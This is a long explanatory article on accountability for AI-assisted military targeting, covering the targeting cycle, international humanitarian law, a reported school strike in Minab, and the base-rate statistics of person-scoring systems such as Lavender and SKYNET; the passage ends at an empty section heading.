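# Accountability for AI-assisted targeting in armed conflict

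## What AI-assisted targeting is and which laws govern it

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, rank or recommend people and places for attack, while a person decides whether to strike. The software is usually called an AI decision-support system. Israel has reportedly used several in Gaza, including Lavender, which scores individuals as suspected militants. The United States has Maven, a military targeting programme that began in 2017 and now runs on a platform built by Palantir. Public attention grew after US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in an operation that reportedly used AI systems. Software cannot stand trial or pay compensation, so someone else has to answer for a strike that kills the wrong people, and it is often unclear who.

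### An invented strike

An army fighting in a neighbouring country is watching a town behind enemy lines. Every morning a program compares new satellite images with old ones and marks what has changed. This week it marks a disused cold store where lorries have begun to arrive at night. Another program checks the records of phones that have been inside the building and gives one owner, a driver, a high score as a probable member of the enemy's supply corps. The driver texts a relative, and a translation program renders the message as "the load goes tonight".

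The army's decision-support platform puts all this on one screen. It ranks the cold store fourth among the day's sixty possible targets and proposes an aircraft and a bomb. An analyst has a few minutes to review the file. She cannot read the driver's dialect and has no time to find someone who can, so she relies on the translation and passes the file up. A legal adviser reads the summary and the commander approves the strike. Software on the drone's video feed labels four figures beside the lorries as adult men. The bomb lands where the crew aimed it. By evening a program has compared images from before and after the strike and marked the building as destroyed. Some days later a local doctor says the four were traders moving onions.

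A commander decided to attack the cold store, but before anyone with authority looked at the file, software had drawn attention to the building, supplied the reason to suspect the driver, and set the file's place in the queue. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a longer fictional example. In it, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whom software has scored seven out of ten, and skips part of it.

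### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise this work as a cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for possible action. The word carries no legal verdict. Under NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, staff must still make a legal assessment before anyone engages a target. The cycle there has six phases, and the American version is nearly the same:

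1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on which kinds of target serve them.
2. Staff develop targets. They work out what a place or person does for the enemy and where it is, and then validate it against the commander's objectives and the law. Validated targets go onto a target list, and protected places go onto a no-strike list.
3. Specialists compare weapons and other means of producing the desired effect, and look for ways to limit unwanted harm.
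4. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results and recommend whether to strike again.

In practice the phases overlap and run at different speeds. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff already know about and can schedule. Dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The cold store would be a dynamic target. Much of the groundwork predates any particular operation because US regional commands keep target databases to support their standing plans, so a strike can depend on a record written long before it.

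Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traced where AI enters a condensed version of this cycle. They judged that using AI to set the overall goals was still more an aspiration than a reality, but it was reportedly already being used to nominate and rank targets. During a mission, AI can track a target or alert operators when a person reaches a given location, and afterwards it can help assess the damage. They also warned that relying on AI early in the cycle can make it harder to establish later how a decision to use force was made. This matters for accountability because the final approval is the easiest step to identify, but the error may have occurred several steps earlier.

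NATO makes commanders responsible for targeting, with support from legal advisers. It calls for formal records of decisions and advice, especially in phase 2, when staff validate a target, and phase 4, when the commander approves it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as an example. A decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action, but it cannot attack, and a person has to act on its output.

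Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between how autonomous weapons and decision-support systems lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore has to foresee what it will do, and can limit where, for how long and against what it operates. With a decision-support system, the safeguard is a user who can challenge or disregard its output.

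The distinction between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest, because a change of setting can move the same equipment from one category to the other. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Operators' behavior can also blur the distinction. If they have so little time, or trust the software so much, that they approve whatever it recommends, Blanchard and Bruun consider the system effectively an autonomous weapon.

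Most rule-making has nevertheless concerned autonomous weapons, partly for historical reasons. Treaty talks on them grew out of worries about drones and robotics, and their mandate covers systems that attack without human intervention, which excludes software that advises a person. Autonomous weapons also gave diplomats a clear and dramatic case to argue about. When SIPRI published its comparison in June 2025, no multilateral forum dealt specifically with decision support.

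Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can narrow the human role in decisions that matter legally. They therefore dispute the assumption that decision support is harmless because a human still decides. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) extends the criticism to AI companies, whose public "red lines" focus on fully autonomous weapons while the same companies help build targeting tools now in use.

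The imbalance affects legal review in practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. It plainly covers autonomous weapons, but its application to decision-support software is less clear. Operators can also use a reviewed system in ways the review did not cover. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Maven, which started as a video-analysis tool that operators later used for targeting.

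### Two bodies of law

Two bodies of international law apply whether the software is used to advise on a strike or to carry it out. The law on the use of force governs whether a state may use force against or inside another state. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* sets out the two exceptions to the UN Charter's prohibition on force: Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. Under IHL, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, must take feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive.

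A strike must comply with both the law on resorting to force and IHL, and it can comply with one while breaking the other. IHL binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Suppose the army in the example invaded its neighbour with no Security Council authorisation and no valid claim of self-defence. Every attack in its campaign is then an unlawful use of force, even though a precise attack on an ammunition depot with no civilians nearby may comply fully with IHL. If the army is instead defending its country against invasion, it has the right to fight, but it still breaks IHL if it bombs the cold store without making the checks that were feasible.

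Human rights law is the main constraint outside armed conflict, for instance when police confront a gunman or a state kills a suspect in a country at peace. It is stricter than IHL about killing, since state agents may generally use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life. A person's membership of an armed group is not enough to justify killing them. Human rights law continues to apply during an armed conflict, but IHL supplies most of the detailed rules on whom and what a force may attack. States disagree about how far their human rights duties apply abroad. Blanchard and Bruun add that the surveillance behind decision-support systems also raises human rights questions. In the example, these would concern the phone records of everyone who had been inside the cold store.

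### Rules and standards

Much of this law uses terms that leave room for judgement. Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, illustrates the difference between rules and standards with traffic law. A legislature can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a safe speed. The speed limit is a rule because it sets in advance which facts lead to which result. "Safe speed" is a standard, so whoever applies it must decide afterwards which facts mattered and what followed from them.

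The law of war contains both rules and standards. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines sets a rule, banning their use by the states that joined it. To find a breach, an investigator has to establish that a member state's soldiers laid such a mine, whatever they hoped to gain. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I sets a standard. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive" in relation to the military advantage anticipated, but doesn't specify how many deaths would be excessive. That depends on what the attacker expected to happen and how valuable the target was, and two honest officers could disagree.

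States had several reasons to prefer standards here. Facts in war vary so much that a fixed rule will often give the wrong answer, which can have serious consequences. Bodansky gives the example of a hypothetical ban on bombing chemical factories. In most cases the pollution might well outweigh the military gain, but the ban would also cover a factory that was vital to the enemy and unlikely to pollute much. Similarly, Townley (2017) points out in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that the mine convention bans even a marked minefield used as a barrier with limited effects. States also make treaties by consent, and it is easier for them to agree that harm must not be "excessive" than to agree on a figure. The argument from varied facts deserves some caution, because Bodansky attributes it to military officials, and standards leave them more discretion.

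The legal standards for attacks make accountability harder. Townley observes that these standards depend heavily on what the attacker knew and intended, but outsiders rarely have the attacker's targeting data and tend to judge by the visible effects. For example, a photograph of the ruined cold store would show the damage but not what the analyst had on her screen.

A program can check an address against a no-strike list, which works like a rule. It can also estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, but Article 51 sets no figure to compare the estimate with, so someone still has to judge whether the harm is excessive. IHL gives commanders a margin of judgement within the bounds of what is reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that if very fast, AI-driven operations become normal, people may start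 to measure "feasible" checks and "excessive" harm against that pace, and accept as reasonable what they would once have condemned.

### Forms of accountability and the responsibility gap

Accountability for a strike can take five forms, each with its own conditions:

- Criminal accountability means that a court convicts and punishes a person for an offence such as a war crime, usually on proof of a guilty state of mind.
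- Disciplinary accountability means that an armed force punishes its own member, for example with a reprimand or dismissal, for neglecting a duty or disobeying an order.
- State responsibility means that a state answers under international law for its forces' breaches, and must stop them and repair the harm.
- Civil liability means that victims obtain compensation from a state, company or individual through a lawsuit.
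- Political accountability means that ministers and commanders have to explain themselves to a legislature or the public, and may lose office or funding.

A responsibility gap exists when a wrong has been done but no person meets the conditions for being held to account. The cold store case could produce one. The analyst trusted a translation she could not check in the time she had. The commander trusted a file that had been through the normal process. The engineers who built the scoring program had never heard of the town. Blanchard and Bruun describe two features of AI that make such gaps more likely. One is the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a complex system produced a given output. The other is the problem of "many hands", in which the result reflects choices by many people at different stages of design and use.

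Not everyone would call the outcome a gap. Assaad and Dorsey argue that nobody can outsource legal duties to technology, and that commanders remain responsible for verifying their targets whatever system they use. Woodcock and Dorsey likewise hold that AI makes responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it. These claims concern who has the duty, and they can be correct even if a gap remains in criminal law. The commander had a duty to verify the cold store, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew and intended.

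The term also does not fit every case in which nobody is held to account. If the analyst knew that the translation program often failed on that dialect and said nothing, it may well be possible to hold the analyst to account, but an investigation is missing. Even if no individual is guilty of a crime, the state may still owe reparation to the families of the four traders.

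## How outdated intelligence becomes a target

The strike on the school in Minab appears to have started from an old database record. On 11 March 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data. The data showed the school building as part of a neighbouring naval base, to which it had once belonged.

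### What a target record holds

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the official US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an account of a June investigation in the Los Angeles Times. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so an analyst can record a change in one of them without updating the target record.

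Every place in the database has a "basic encyclopedia" number. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a particular agency or command is responsible for maintaining the intelligence filed under each number. A record gives the place's location, its function and the date of the last review. A record for the cold store might give its coordinates, the description "supply depot, disused" and a review date from five years ago. The function matters most for Minab, because anyone who later opens the record learns from it what kind of place they are looking at.

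A record goes through several more steps before it becomes a target. Analysts from the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite images, work at the regional commands, where they develop targets with military planners. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer images. The command that will carry out the strike must also check what the agencies send it, and military lawyers scrutinise its target list. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human reviewers take a last look in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images of the site. US doctrine also provides for "vetting", a separate check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but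 makes it optional.

Analysts are reportedly supposed to revalidate each record every three to five years by confirming that the place is still what the record describes. If a command held 10,000 records (an invented figure) and revalidated each one every four years, its analysts would have to finish ten every working day. Some records would still be wrong, because a barracks can become a school in one summer while its record still shows a recent review date.

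When there are too few analysts, they have to put off some records, likely those that seemed unimportant in peacetime. The DIA had historically paid more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was ten or even twenty years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

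The problem is older than military AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

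### What Maven does with a record

The Maven Smart System combines stored intelligence with newer information. Albergotti lists satellite images, radar and reports from human sources among its inputs. The system links information about the same place or object, so an old database entry, a recent image and an informant's report can appear together on one map. It can also suggest targets and help staff decide which to strike first and with what, including the fuel and munitions. The result is a target package, the file on which a commander bases a decision. It identifies the place, the reasons for attacking it and a proposed method. Planning that used to take hours or days can take minutes.

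Nothing in this process guarantees that anyone has checked the original record. If the database lists a building as naval, software that ranks sites by the campaign's priorities will rank it as naval. That could have had a perverse effect in this war, because President Trump had made Iran's navy one of the main objects of attack, and records that the DIA had long treated as secondary suddenly supplied some of the most wanted targets. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* describes a related weakness: after staff add an entry to a target database in Maven, it's possible that nobody reviews it again until someone considers a strike.

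Accounts differ on what language models do inside Maven. Albergotti says that Claude, Anthropic's model, scans documents and summarises the relevant ones. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These accounts may partly describe the same work in different terms, since a list of points of interest becomes a list of suggested targets once officers start striking from it. Some reports also link Grok, xAI's model, to Maven, but the accounts of the Minab strike concern Claude.

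On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed only in general terms that US forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data for the operations (Amnesty International, 2026). Claims about the roles of Maven and Claude in choosing particular targets rest on journalists' sources, most of them anonymous, and nobody has published the Minab target package.

### The site before the war

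The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound used by the corps's navy. Satellite images from 2013 still show a single compound. The best account of what changed comes from Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images and testimony and that investigated the Minab attack with Sky News. Their findings came out on 16 July, and Samaneh Moafi, one of the researchers, explained them in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*.

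By October 2015 the watchtower and other signs of military use were gone, and the building had new entrances. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base. By 2017 the playgrounds had a football pitch and lines for school assemblies, and by 2018 the walls were blue and pink to mark the boys' and girls' sections. Some of the satellite images show children playing. The New York Times had found most of the same changes in March.

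A researcher could also have found the school without a satellite. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the pupils. Forensic Architecture used pictures and videos from the school's website to build a digital model of the interior, checked every room and found no space set aside for another purpose. This is strong evidence that the building was a working school. No one disputes that there was a base next door, but it is less clear how much the IRGC still used it. Minab's mayor has said that military personnel left about 15 years ago, while US investigators treated it as a naval base.

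In 2019, at least one American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag that the site had changed, the Los Angeles Times found. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but no one updated its record. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same episode.

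"Outdated intelligence" only partly describes what went wrong. Ten years passed between the building of the wall and the strike, enough time for two scheduled reviews even at the slowest reported interval. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrances and the painted playground were already visible. Either nobody looked closely at that imagery, or somebody did and the record still wasn't updated.

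Reports also differ on how the record labelled the building. The New York Times reported that the DIA's "target coding" labelled it a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. The Los Angeles Times investigation reported that it was labelled a naval facility. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on the US target list, by one account as a factory. The difference matters because a factory label would suggest that someone had assessed the building separately and got it wrong, whereas a naval label could have survived from when the building was part of the base.

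### The rush to prepare targets

On 7 July, CNN cited three sources who said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. CNN later repeated the finding and cited two of the sources as saying that the commanders did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of CNN's account, reports that top Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to produce targets quickly just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update the intelligence on every target, so they started with "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-level" targets, including the Minab site, went without an update. In both MIDB and MARS, the information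 on Iranian targets was marked as needing an update before use.

This order of work was defensible in itself, since information about a mobile launcher's position can be out of date within hours. But commanders should then have held back the low-level targets until analysts reached them. The sources describe no need to hit an apparently fixed naval building on the first morning, and none is obvious.

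Other pressures added to the backlog. Newswav reported that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. NPR reported that the Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm teams that used to help check targets and build no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026). It is impossible to say whether those teams would have caught this error, but finding schools near military sites was the kind of work they did.

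It is unclear how far staff carried out the usual checks. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone started the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping that step would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. In March, Albergotti likewise described normal practice, in which a human review takes place one or two days before a strike. CNN's later account gives some reason to doubt that staff followed normal practice for low-level targets.

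### The strikes of 28 February

US and Israeli attacks across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff at the school learned of the attacks and began calling parents to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived by the time the missiles struck.

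Forensic Architecture puts the first strikes in Minab at around 11.20, though the provincial governor had given an earlier time of 10.45. Nine strikes landed in about a minute and a half. The first fell 130 metres from the school, and the fourth hit the school about ten seconds later. Moafi describes a nine-year-old boy, Mohammad Taha, who was playing in the yard when the first missile landed, ran to his classroom for safety and was killed there.

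A second wave hit the area while families and rescuers were digging through the rubble. Moafi argues that US forces had ample opportunity to reconsider by then, because Iranian news outlets had been reporting an attack on a girls' school since about 1.45 p.m. That argument depends on when the second wave hit. One reconstruction puts it at about 2.30 p.m., which would leave roughly 45 minutes for someone to notice the reports and stop the strike. An earlier New York Times analysis found that the base was hit again within around two hours of the first strikes, which would put the second wave before the news reports. There is no public evidence about whether anyone involved in the second wave had learned of the school.

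The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video from the second wave shows a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States was the only country in the war that used them. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell traced this to an early intelligence assessment, dismissed almost immediately, that the missile might be Iranian. By June the US government had not formally admitted causing the deaths, according to Airwars (2026), though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

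Published death tolls differ by several dozen:

- Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, as reported in March by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.
- Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175, most of them children, according to The New York Times.
- Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under the age of 12.
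- Democracy Now! gave at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers in July.
- Airwars, which set out to identify each victim by name, counted at least 157 dead in its October update. Its figure covers the school and an adjacent pharmacy.

The number 168 appears in this list both as a count of children and as a count of everyone killed, so some outlets may have confused the two. Later breakdowns by age and occupation show about 120 children, along with 26 teachers and several parents who had come to the school. The Airwars count is probably the best guide to the minimum, because it is based on a list of names that others can check. It could still be too low, since searchers never found the remains of three missing children.

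### Did AI misidentify the school?

Many people suspected from the start that AI was involved. US forces had reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a public dispute when the war began. AI could have misidentified the school only if a program had processed images or documents about the building and wrongly classified it as military.

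No published evidence shows that this happened. A simpler explanation is that the site was already in the database, with a military label that had been correct when the building belonged to the base. Albergotti's sources considered the compound a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list built over decades, and said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The official investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely.

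These officials and former officers may have had reasons to protect a programme the military depends on. But they also blamed the military's own staff, and later reports of an unseen note and ignored warnings support their account. So I don't expect further disclosures to show that software invented the military label. It is harder to rule out that AI helped select the site. If Claude or another part of Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, the Minab record could have been among them, and software could have moved it up the list without any new assessment of the building.

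Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an image comparison or even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but only if the system had access to the right information and had been told to look. The 2019 note was in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The databases also displayed warnings that their information needed updating, and commanders reportedly went ahead anyway. A better program might have given a more specific warning, such as "this building is listed as a school", which would have been harder to ignore, but someone would still have had to act on it.

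The other explanation is that software carried a human record-keeping error into a strike too quickly for anyone to check it. There is good evidence that the error was in the record, that people had several chances to correct it, and that the coordinates went from the database into the strike. The claim that speed was the reason nobody checked is more doubtful.

Faster planning can multiply old errors. Suppose one record in 200 describes a building that has since become civilian, and staff have time to recheck 300 records before a war. If the force plans 300 strikes, it can recheck every site, but if new software lets it plan 1,000, 700 sites go unchecked and it should expect to hit three or four civilian buildings by mistake. These errors occur because the software speeds up planning but not checking, even though it misidentifies nothing itself. The reported figures from Iran fit this pattern.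 The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days.

But the same error happened in Belgrade in 1999, when targeting was much slower, and a cruise-missile strike on a known naval base hardly needed AI. The pressure to produce targets came from senior officials. According to CNN's sources, the systems flagged the data as old. Those who approved the strikes could have removed the unrevised sites from the first day's list and struck the others as planned. If the sources are right, the immediate cause was a decision to accept unchecked records, and AI most likely contributed by making a very large first day of strikes feasible. A commander who overrode a warning is easier to hold accountable than one who never had reason to doubt the file.

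Bloomberg's 18 September report of a chain of preventable failures is consistent with this reading. Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts had suggested automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Such a check might well have caught the Minab error, since the school had a business listing. It would be less useful for a school with no online presence, and if it produced thousands of mismatches on the eve of a war, reviewers would face the same backlog.

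### What remains unknown

The Pentagon's investigation had produced no public findings by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. A UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes. Several facts that would help to assign responsibility are still missing from the public record:

- The history of the record. It is not publicly known who last reviewed the Minab entry, when, or which images they used. In March investigators themselves did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA held something newer.
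- The warnings. CNN's sources described warnings about Iranian targets in general and said that bypassing them contributed directly to this strike. They did not publicly identify the commander who approved it, and it is unclear whether that person saw a warning attached to this particular site.
- The role of Maven. No published document shows whether Maven or Claude suggested the site, ranked it or summarised its file, or whether planners took it straight from an older list.
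- The second wave. Investigators would need the times at which US forces received their first damage assessments and reports of a school, along with the time of the last order to strike.

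## How software scores and filters people as possible targets

The Minab school was in a target database long before any software ranked it. Software can also list people whom no analyst had suspected, by searching data on a whole population for those who resemble known fighters. The driver in the cold store example was identified this way, and Israel's Lavender system reportedly worked the same way in Gaza. Because it searches so many people, such a program can list thousands of civilians even if it is wrong about very few people in every thousand.

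### From phone records to a list

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases into groups. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts assemble training examples. These are people they already believe to be fighters, along with people they take to be civilians, who may simply be a random sample of phone users.
2. Engineers choose features, the measurable facts that the program will compare. A feature might be how often a phone gets a new SIM card, where it spends the night, or how many of its contacts are on file as fighters.
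3. The program works out which features, alone or in combination, best separate the two groups of examples.
4. It applies the resulting formula to everyone else in the data and gives each person a score, say from 1 to 100.
5. Someone sets a threshold, such as 70.
6. Everyone who scores above the threshold goes onto a list for analysts to review.

The score measures how closely a person's data resembles the data of the people labelled as fighters. Unless someone has checked the scores against known cases, a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance that the person is a fighter. Suppose the driver scored highly because the phone was at the cold store overnight and was often used to call soldiers in the supply corps. A trader who sold onions to the army's kitchens would have much the same phone data.

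### Where errors enter

The labels on the training examples come from earlier intelligence, and the program treats them as correct. If analysts wrongly recorded a fighter's brother as a fighter, the program learns to flag people like the brother. The error can grow if an army records the men it kills as fighters without checking and later retrains the program on those records, because the program's own false positives then become training examples labelled as fighters.

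A loose definition of "fighter" does similar damage even when every record is accurate. Hamas has an armed wing, but it also ran Gaza's government, with police officers and rescue workers on its payroll. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, quoted a source who had worked with the Israeli military's data scientists. The source said the data scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program trained this way will mark other rescue workers as operatives, and those results will count as correct under the definition used to train it.

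A different kind of error arises because the program scores phones rather than the people the army attacks. Relatives share phones, and people sell them or give them away. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people who were using a militant's former phone, or who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

Missing data can make scores less reliable, and so can changes in people's habits after a program is trained. Someone who rarely uses a phone leaves little data to score. In a 2021 book on building a "target machine", the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, listed frequent changes of phone and address among the useful signs of a militant. But on 13 October 2023 the Israeli army told 1.1 million people to leave northern Gaza, and by late November about 1.7 million had been displaced, according to UN figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination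 factory’* (2023). Changing address was by then common among ordinary families too. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used that feature or whether anyone adjusted it.

Social ties can also make a civilian look like a combatant. In the fictional case by Airwars, the evidence against the suspect includes six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and about 30% of the suspect's Facebook contacts belong to the enemy army. A barber or a teacher in a garrison town could easily have as many such calls and contacts.

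### Base rates

Even a program with good labels and good data can produce a poor list if fighters are rare. Imagine a territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The program finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians. The list then contains:

- 27,000 fighters, which is 90% of 30,000
- 9,700 civilians, which is 1% of 970,000

The program's list contains 36,700 people, of whom 27,000 are fighters, so its precision is about 74%. Roughly one person in four on the list is a civilian, even though the program wrongly flagged only one civilian in a hundred.

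If only 3,000 of the adults are fighters and the program's error rates stay the same, it finds 2,700 fighters and wrongly marks 9,970 civilians. Precision falls to about 21%, so almost four in five people on the list are civilians. This happens only because the base rate, the share of fighters in the population, has dropped from 3% to 0.3%.

The general formula is:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

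Here *b* is the base rate, or the share of people in the data who are fighters, *d* is the share of fighters that the program finds, and *f* is the share of civilians that it wrongly marks. When *b* is small, nearly everyone in the data is a civilian, so the program can mark more civilians than fighters even if *f* is tiny.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. In the second case, the program wrongly marks 9,970 civilians and misses 300 fighters. That is 10,270 errors among a million people, so its developers could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. In the first case, a program that marked nobody would be 97% accurate.

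An army may also know the base rate only roughly, and the rate can change during a war. If most of the fighters leave a district and the civilians stay, a program that worked tolerably before will do worse, even though its code hasn't changed.

### Moving the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many names the program produces and how many of them are wrong. The table continues the example with 30,000 fighters. The middle row is the case above, and the rates in the other two rows are invented but typical of such systems.

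| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Total | Precision | Precision if only 3,000 are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 18,970 | 95% | 64% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 74% | 21% |
| Loose | 29,100 (97%) | 48,500 (5%) | 77,600 | 38% | 6% |

Each time the threshold is loosened, the people added are more likely to be civilians than those already on the list. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 9,000 fighters and 8,730 civilians, so about half of the new names are civilians. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 2,100 fighters and 38,800 civilians, or about 18 civilians for every extra fighter. A commander who hears only that precision has fallen from 74% to 38% could miss how few of the newest names are fighters.

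The right threshold depends on what happens to the people on the list. If an analyst will spend a day on each name, a loose threshold may be sensible, because it misses few fighters and the analyst can remove the civilians. If the next step is to bomb the people listed, even the strict threshold leaves 970 civilians among them. IHL requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify what score would remove that doubt.

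The danger is that an army sets the threshold for the first use and then uses the list for the second. Pressure for more targets makes this more likely because lowering the threshold is the quickest way to produce them.

### SKYNET

The United States had tried scoring people years earlier by their phone metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In 2015 The Intercept published slides, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, about a National Security Agency (NSA) program called SKYNET. The program searched the records of about 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan for people who might be carrying messages for al-Qaeda. Among other things, it looked at travel patterns, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and whether a phone seldom made calls but often received them.

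The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. It trained the program on six of them and tested whether the program could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen users. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18% of the other users as couriers. After the NSA added more training examples, that rate fell to 0.008%.

Among 55 million users, these rates of 0.18% and 0.008% would wrongly flag 99,000 and 4,400 people. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers (an invented and probably generous figure), the better version would have found 500 of them and flagged 4,400 other people, so only about 10% of those flagged would have been couriers. The estimate that it missed half the couriers is also based on just seven people, too few to trust.

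One slide singled out a high-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The phone belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide listed Zaidan as both a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and an employee of Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same places as a courier and talks to some of the same people, so the program may have worked as designed when it gave his phone a high score.

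No public evidence ties SKYNET's scores directly to strikes, though a 2016 article in Ars Technica suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The slides describe a way of finding people to investigate, and independent counts put all deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan at a few thousand, so the United States did not attack everyone whom the early version would have marked. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata, which shows that phone records contributed to strikes but not that SKYNET's scores did.

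### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

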